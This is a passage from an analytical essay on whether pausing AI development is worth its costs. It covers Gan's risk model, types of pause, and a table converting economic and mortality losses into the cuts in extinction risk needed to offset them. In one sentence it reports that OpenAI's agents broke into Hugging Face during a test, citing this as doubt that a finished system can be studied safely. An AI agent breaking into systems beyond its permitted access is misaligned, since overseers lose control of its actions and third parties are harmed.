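All of these calculations assume that waiting lowers the risk at some rate, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan shows why this rate can't be taken for granted. Some of the danger comes from running a powerful model, and grows the longer people use it. The rest comes from training a stronger one, and depends on how much capability increases, not on how fast. If developers slow down but learn nothing about safety, they still take every dangerous step eventually and run each model for longer along the way, so they postpone the danger and slightly increase it.

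As an example, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guesses that the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and that careful regulation could cut it to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a one-year pause at the start and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove about 8 percent of all later danger to achieve that reduction. The calculation assumes the 40 percent figure, so it is not evidence that a pause works.

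The formula is still useful for comparing kinds of pause. Gan assumes that if companies spent the year using all their chips to serve customers, they would learn about safety half as fast, and the risk would fall only to about 57 percent. If they learned nothing, it would rise to about 76 percent. An inference-only pause would preserve most of AI's current benefits, as advocates of separability want, but it would also take computing power away from the research meant to justify the pause.

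Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the model, running the most advanced AI system for one more month at the end of full-speed development would carry a risk of roughly 45 percent. Bostrom assumes that developers can hold back a finished system and study it safely, but that assumption is hard to rely on because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

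Gan's most cautious plan uses all computing power for safety research for a year. Development then resumes along its original path, a year late, and all spare computing power still goes to safety. Even if the research is only about 70 percent as productive as in the main example, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose everything they would have received from the company in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. AI's realized gains enter the model through these losses, but Gan doesn't convert lost services into risk, so the reader has to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

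### What a pause would have to achieve

Jones's value for a year of life lets us convert the losses from a two-year pause into the cut in extinction risk that would offset them. For lost output, the required cut is the percentage lost divided by six. For deaths, it is the number of deaths the delay would cause divided by the world's population.

| Loss from a two-year pause | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
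|---|---|
| Output 0.07% lower (Acemoglu's estimate, half needing new training) | 0.01 |
| Output 1.5% lower (Goldman Sachs's estimate, half needing new training) | 0.25 |
| Output 20% lower (10 points a year, all needing new training) | About 3 |
| Late treatments that would prevent 1 death in 100 | 0.015 |
| Late treatments that would prevent every death | 1.5 |

These figures count only the benefits to people alive during and after the pause, and treat each death as equally bad. The required cuts in risk would be smaller if the figures also gave weight to future generations who would never be born after an extinction. By the same method, Barnett's estimate of a billion deaths from a ten-year delay would require a cut of about 12 percentage points.

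Ordinary productivity gains barely change the result. Doubling Goldman Sachs's estimate would raise the required cut from 0.25 to 0.5 points. In Bostrom's case where success raises remaining lifespan to 60 years, the acceptable risk is 33 percent. Increasing consumption by 10 percent would raise that to only about 34 percent, while ten more years of life would raise it to 43 percent.

Evidence about what a pause achieves could change the result much more. Suppose the risk at full speed is 5 percent instead of 75. With the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, a one-year pause would lower it to about 2 percent. On Goldman Sachs's estimate, that three-point cut would be worth about 24 times the output lost in one year. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, the risk would not fall, and even the smallest loss in the table would be too large to justify. Even if they learned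 a great deal, a pause could still fail this test if a rival kept developing AI.

The larger losses in the table would probably come with larger risks, as in the two-world example and as Jones expects. Combining those rows with a low estimate of the danger would therefore be a mistake.

In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that AI's benefits could justify the risk of extinction only if that risk were negligible, and suggest less than 0.001 percent per century. A new drug's side effects harm only the people who take it, whereas extinction would harm everyone and be irreversible. On this view, no gain from AI, however large or certain, would justify accepting a higher risk.

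Such a strict limit is hard to defend if we count only people alive today. A 0.001 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, while a two-year delay to treatments that prevent one death in a hundred would lead to about 1.2 million more deaths. The limit is much easier to defend once we also count all the future generations who could live if humanity survives.
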